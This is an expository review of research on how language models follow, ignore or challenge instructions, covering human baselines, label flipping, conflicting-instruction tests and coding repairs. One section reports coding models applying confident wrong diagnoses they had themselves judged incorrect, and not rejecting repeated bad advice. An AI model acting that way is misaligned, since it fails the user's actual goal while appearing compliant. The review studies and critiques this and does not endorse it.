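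Lampinen advises giving models examples whenever people get them, trying several prompts, and measuring human performance on the same task. Lampinen cites the 2023 study as one illustration of why the last step matters.

This argument applies only partly to the models in the 2023 study. Their developers had already tuned them to answer questions directly, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also received a message telling them to expect a yes-or-no question. Examples with NLI labels would teach a model the hidden task, as in the 2022 few-shot tests, but practice items from unrelated tasks might prepare it for the test without revealing that task.

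### A comprehension test with and without rereading

A dispute over reading comprehension illustrates how much people's scores depend on the test procedure. In *Testing AI on Language Comprehension Tasks Reveals Insensitivity to Underlying Meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) gave short questions to seven models and to people, and argued that the models lag behind. People scored about 90%. In one item, Cleo kissed Alice and Mary kissed them both, and the question is, "In this context, was Mary kissed?" The expected answer is "no", because the item doesn't mention anyone kissing Mary.

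Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) suspected that people did so well because they could look back at the statements. In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well as Humans*, they gave the same items to 120 new participants. Half saw the statements and the question together and scored 85.2%. The other half saw the question only after the statements had disappeared and scored 73.0%, below Falcon-180B (76%) and GPT-4 (81%) in the original data.

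In the final version of their paper, *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better Than Humans* (2026), Rakshit, Hu and colleagues also address why even people who could reread scored below the original 90%. They point out that Dentella and colleagues had counted very easy attention checks in the score. These made up 5% of the trials, so including them would raise 85.2% to only about 86%, which leaves most of the gap unexplained.

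Researchers could reasonably disagree about which human score to compare with a model's. Rakshit and colleagues prefer the lower score, from the version without rereading, because people normally hear or read language once, and scanning back for an answer is closer to solving a puzzle. But they acknowledge that a model has access to the whole text while it answers, which makes the version with rereading seem the closer match. On that version, people beat all the models whose data came from Dentella and colleagues, so how those models rank against people depends on the choice of score. The choice doesn't affect the ranking of newer models, because o1-mini and GPT-5 answered every item correctly. This problem affects the 2023 instruction study less, since its participants could reread the passage and the instruction before answering.

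Scoring also affected the results. Rakshit and colleagues had other people review 840 free-text answers from the models. At least 80% of the reviewers judged 191 answers right that the original researchers had marked wrong, and for 54 answers the disagreement went the other way. As with the irrelevant prompts, people also made some of the same mistakes as the models. Both people and some of the weaker models had trouble with the items about kissing, hugging and greeting, where it is natural to assume that the action was mutual.

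Weak human comparisons are common well beyond these two disputes. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, checked 115 human comparisons against a list of good practices and found shortcomings in how researchers ran and documented them. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, developers should state how many people took part in a human comparison, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's.

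## Do newer models obey an instruction that conflicts with the familiar task?

In tests from 2025 and 2026, large models usually obeyed an instruction that conflicted with a familiar task, while small models usually did the familiar task anyway. As with the misleading prompts in the 2023 comparison with people, obeying the instruction in these tests gives a different answer from doing the familiar task. But in some of the newer tests, a model scores higher by challenging a flawed question or ignoring bad advice, so more obedience isn't always better.

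### Tests from 2022 and 2023

Webson and Pavlick's few-shot results left open what a model gets from labelled examples. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) put 16 examples in the prompt and gave them random labels. Across six models, from GPT-2 Large to GPT-3, scores usually fell by no more than 5 points. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points in three of the four setups tested. The examples seem to have helped mainly by showing what kind of text, answers and layout to expect. Webson and Pavlick also put GPT-3's examples in the prompt, so it may have recognised NLI from them whatever the template said.

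In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) negated ordinary instructions, for example by asking for the "incorrect answer" instead of the correct one. On nine datasets, larger models of GPT-3 and OPT, Meta's counterpart to GPT-3, did worse with the negated prompts than smaller ones. The average of the normal and negated scores stayed near 50%.

A model that ignores the negation would produce this pattern. If it picks the correct answer to the original task 80% of the time under both prompts, it scores 80% on the original prompt and 20% on the negated one. A model that picks it 90% of the time scores 90% and 10%. The larger models may therefore have been no worse at negation, but better at the original task and no better at responding to the word "incorrect". The instruction-tuned models T0 and InstructGPT also did worse as they got larger. Jang and colleagues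 tested three 13-year-olds on three of the tasks, and even with the best method, the models' averaged score was 31.3 points below the children's.

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested instruction tuning by training a 770-million-parameter T5 on hundreds of tasks, once with full written definitions and once with definitions cut down to a list of permitted answers (or to nothing, for tasks with free-text answers). The two versions scored almost the same on new tasks. With very little training data, a tuned model scored 43% on classification tasks, compared with 42.6% for random guessing among the permitted answers. This fits the suspicion that the definitions of Mishra and colleagues helped partly by naming the permitted answers.

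But both versions also received two worked examples of each task, which could have made the definitions redundant. Guessing can't explain all of the gain either, since accuracy rose to 52% with 200 training items per task. Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on more varied instructions, did rely on definitions. Its score on free-text tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8 without them.

Two other teams tested whether models could give up the usual meaning of a label. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, flipped the label of every example in the prompt, so positive reviews were labeled "negative". The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, measured against the normal labels, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it had mostly adopted the flipped labels. Small models hardly changed their answers.

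Instruction tuning seemed to make models more likely to stick to the familiar task. The accuracy of Google's PaLM fell to 31%, while that of its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never fell clearly below chance. Not all instruction tuning can have this effect, though, because text-davinci-002 also belonged to a family tuned to follow instructions. The largest models could also learn arbitrary codes for the answers. With "foo" and "bar" as the answers on RTE, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scored above 80%, whereas T0 had struggled with codes like "cat" and "dog" in 2022.

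In *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) used instructions that said which answer word stood for each label, and gave no examples. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 did almost as well with neutral answer words like "foo" and "bar" as with natural ones. When the instructions flipped the label names, its average accuracy over nine datasets was close to chance.

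That average combines very different results across tasks. GPT-4 lost only 5 points on a set of film reviews but 99 points on SICK, an NLI dataset. A 99-point loss means it went from almost always right to almost always wrong, so it was giving the unflipped answer rather than guessing. Asking it to reason step by step helped a lot on NLI, though its average remained 24.3 points below its score with natural labels. Webson and Pavlick used NLI in both of their studies, so they may have picked a task on which models were unusually likely to keep giving the usual answer.

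### Measuring how often a model ignores the instruction

In July 2026, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, reported tests of five Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, all with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Each model answered every item under a standard instruction and under a conflicting one. The conflicting instruction asked for an incorrect option in a multiple-choice question, the opposite sentiment of a text, or twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. Their main measure is the instruction-following failure rate:

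$$\text{IFFR} = P(\hat{y}^{\text{ns}} = y \mid \hat{y}^{\text{s}} = y)$$

Here $y$ is the usual correct answer, $\hat{y}^{\text{s}}$ is the model's answer under the standard instruction, and $\hat{y}^{\text{ns}}$ is its answer under the conflicting (non-standard) one. The rate is how often the model still gives the usual answer under the conflicting instruction, counting only items it answers correctly under the standard instruction.

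Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly under the normal instruction. When told to choose a wrong option, it still picks the right one on 60 of those 80, so its failure rate is 60/80, or 75%. A weaker model answers only 10 questions correctly, and picks the right option on the same 10 when told not to, so its failure rate is 100%. If we simply counted right answers under the conflicting instruction, the weaker model would have only 10 out of 100 and would look more obedient than the stronger one.

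The table gives failure rates in percent for six of the nine datasets, averaged over three wordings of each instruction.

| Dataset | Conflicting instruction | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-Middle (reading) | Choose an incorrect option | 95.7 | 98.0 | 80.7 | 25.1 | 4.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | Choose an incorrect option | 79.8 | 92.1 | 36.1 | 20.1 | 0.5 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | Give the opposite sentiment | 93.6 | 84.1 | 36.8 | 49.9 | 8.6 |
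| FinancialPhraseBank (news) | Give the opposite sentiment | 97.7 | 94.1 | 32.5 | 57.3 | 2.4 |
| Calc-asdiv-a (arithmetic) | Give twice the answer | 60.1 | 24.2 | 29.7 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | Give twice the answer | 60.7 | 21.5 | 19.9 | 5.2 | 17.7 |

On the news sentences, the smallest model failed by doing the standard task when told to do the reverse. A lack of ability can't explain these failures, because it classified 93% of the sentences correctly under the standard instruction. The largest model nearly always obeyed the reversed instruction.

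The improvement between these extremes is uneven. On the news sentences, the 9B model failed more often than the 4B model, and its failure rate had a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings. With three values, a standard deviation that large means two of them were more than 80 points apart. So the 9B model almost always obeyed one wording and usually ignored another with the same meaning.

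The arithmetic rates are harder to interpret because any number other than the usual answer counts as a success, even if it isn't double that answer. The 2B model's rate of 21.5% on MultiArith therefore isn't a sign of obedience, especially as the model solved only about 11 of the 180 problems normally.

The 27B model is the one clear exception to the benefit of size. It normally solved 97% of MultiArith problems, but it gave the undoubled answer to 17.7% of those it could solve, compared with 5.2% for the 9B model. Farajidizaji and Raina suggest that the largest model sometimes reverts to the familiar task. But the 9B model was worse at arithmetic, so some of its apparent successes may be miscalculations.

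### Unusual requests and the effect of reasoning

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, September 2025) tested a wider range of models, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4. Its 1,012 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, go against habits models pick up in training. The eight types include requests for deliberate typos, code without comments, and advice without lists or paragraph breaks. In another type, the model gets ten easy questions and must answer exactly five correctly.

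One type of question rewards a model for objecting. For example, one asks how many televisions a factory makes in 20 days if its two workshops make 36 and 40 a day. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519, so a good reply has to point out that none of them is right.

Other language models did the scoring, and their scores matched human-checked scores 98% of the time in validation. The table shows English scores, in percent, for some of the models tested.

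| Model | All eight types | Deliberately wrong answers | Flawed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high effort | 75.7 | 78.9 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 73.7 | 75.3 | 60.0 |
| Claude 4 Opus, reasoning | 67.2 | 90.3 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 54.2 | 58.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 40.3 | 21.9 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 49.2 | 57.4 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | 30.4 | 14.3 | 27.0 |

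Reasoning before answering raised the larger Qwen3 model's score by 14 points and the smaller one's by 19, and the gains were even larger in Chinese. ByteDance's Doubao, which can reason or answer directly, also did better when it reasoned. Zhang and colleagues say the gap arises because models without reasoning fall back on the kinds of instruction common in their training.

That explanation doesn't fit the flawed questions, where the reasoning versions of both Qwen3 models did much worse than the others. Perhaps reasoning makes a model more likely to do what the question literally asks. That would help it get exactly five answers wrong, but would also lead it to pick one of four wrong totals for the televisions.

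These scores describe models that are more than a year old, and newer ones may do much better.

### Letters, numbers and Roman numerals

Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, argued that models fail at even simpler instructions. They tested 20 open instruction-tuned models (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, changing only the option labels. Models averaged 63.1% when the options were numbered 1 to 4 and the instruction was to reply with only the number. They averaged 42.2% with letters and 32.6% with Roman numerals.

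Most of this gap probably reflects the format of the answers rather than knowledge. Lim and Lim counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the right label, so a model that chose the right option but added its text got no credit. The smaller Phi-3 model scored 64.4% with numbers and 0.03% with letters. Random letters would have scored about 25%, so the model must almost never have replied with a bare letter. On the harder MMLU-Pro, many models replied with numerals when told to use letters. Using the wrong format is still a failure to follow the instruction, but it is less serious than doing the wrong task.

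Lim and Lim also compressed the models to 4 bits per weight to fit them on a single graphics card, tested models in the 70-billion-parameter class on only 5% of the questions, and left out proprietary models. Not all the models they tested showed this weakness. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen and OLMo-2 models scored within about a point of their best whichever labels they got.

### When the instruction is a mistake

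*Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues, July 2026) examines a case where obedience does harm. Five coding models had to repair 538 short Python programs, each with a bug and a set of tests. The models got either a correct diagnosis or a confident wrong one. One program called a method named "to_back", but a typo in the method's definition had named it "to_backt". The wrong diagnosis attributed the bug to the code turning right and included an instruction to change that.

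Jaiswal and colleagues separately asked the models whether the wrong diagnoses had found the real cause, and the answers were overwhelmingly no. The team concluded that models recognise an incorrect instruction and follow it anyway, which they call "blind obedience". The table shows the share of programs that passed all their tests after the repair, calculated from the team's reported counts.

| Model | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis |
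|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90% | 66% |
| GLM-5 | 87% | 56% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 74% | 58% |

The models clearly repaired fewer programs with a wrong diagnosis than with a correct one, but "blind obedience" is too strong. Every model still repaired most of the programs with a wrong diagnosis, and GPT-5.3 Codex repaired 459 of the 538. The difference between wrong and correct diagnoses also combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. Comparing a wrong diagnosis with no diagnosis isolates the harm, and Jaiswal and colleagues report that the three open models did worse with a wrong diagnosis than with none.

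The evidence that models recognised the mistake is also incomplete. The team asked for judgments only on wrong diagnoses, so a model that called every diagnosis wrong would have done as well as one that could tell right from wrong.

Repeated bad advice produced more worrying results. The team took the programs that a model had damaged and gave that model up to five more wrong diagnoses, each with a failing test. The models were no more likely to reject the advice in later rounds than in the first, even as the evidence against it grew. They used little or no reasoning in these tests. More reasoning didn't help in a separate trial, but replies were limited to 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and most models often reached that limit before writing any code.

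A good assistant would fix the typo, leave the turning code alone and tell the user why. The user asked for the change only to get a working program. A request for a wrong answer is different, because nothing else in the prompt suggests that the user wants the right one. For example, a teacher might need wrong options for a quiz.

If we only count how often a model follows instructions, a model that ignores the diagnosis and repairs the program fails in the same way as a small Qwen model that picks the right option when told not to, even though only the first model has served its user. Tests can also differ in which response they score as correct. In one experiment, Lim and Lim removed the text of the options and left only the labels. A model that pointed this out would have scored zero, while *Inverse IFEval* gives credit for that kind of objection.

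So obedience alone is a poor measure of understanding. A better test is whether the same model follows a strange but clear request and also challenges a mistaken one. Two columns of the *Inverse IFEval* table allow a rough check. o3 and GPT-5 did fairly well both when asked for deliberately wrong answers and when given flawed questions. Claude 4 Opus did best of the models shown on deliberately wrong answers but scored only 30% on flawed questions, which suggests that it was better at complying than at noticing problems with the request.

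### Do instructions and examples work in the same way inside a model?

Researchers can also look for an instruction's effect inside the model. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared two prompts asking for the capital of Egypt. One gave examples, such as Japan and Tokyo, and the other instructed the model to map a country to its capital. They wanted to know whether the model uses the same attention heads for both prompts. Attention heads are components that carry information from one part of the text to another.

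They first averaged each head's output over prompts on which the model succeeded. They then gave the model an uninformative prompt, such as one with a Wikipedia passage in place of the instruction, inserted one head's average output, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The sum of the average outputs of the 20 most helpful heads is a "function vector" for the task.

When the team gave models a question without an instruction and added a vector obtained from instructions to the models' internal activity, accuracy rose from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The vector must therefore have carried information about which task to do.

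The models used mostly different heads for examples and instructions. The top 20 heads for each had 7 in common in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models and 4 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. This overlap is far more than chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, although for some models adding the same vector twice did about as well.

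If examples and instructions work through partly separate routes, that would help explain how labelled examples could make up for a useless instruction. But the models Davidson and colleagues tested had at most 8 billion parameters, and an instruction to name a capital may only need to select a task that the model already knows. They also didn't test prompts whose instruction and examples call for different tasks, so we can't tell from their results which one a model would follow.
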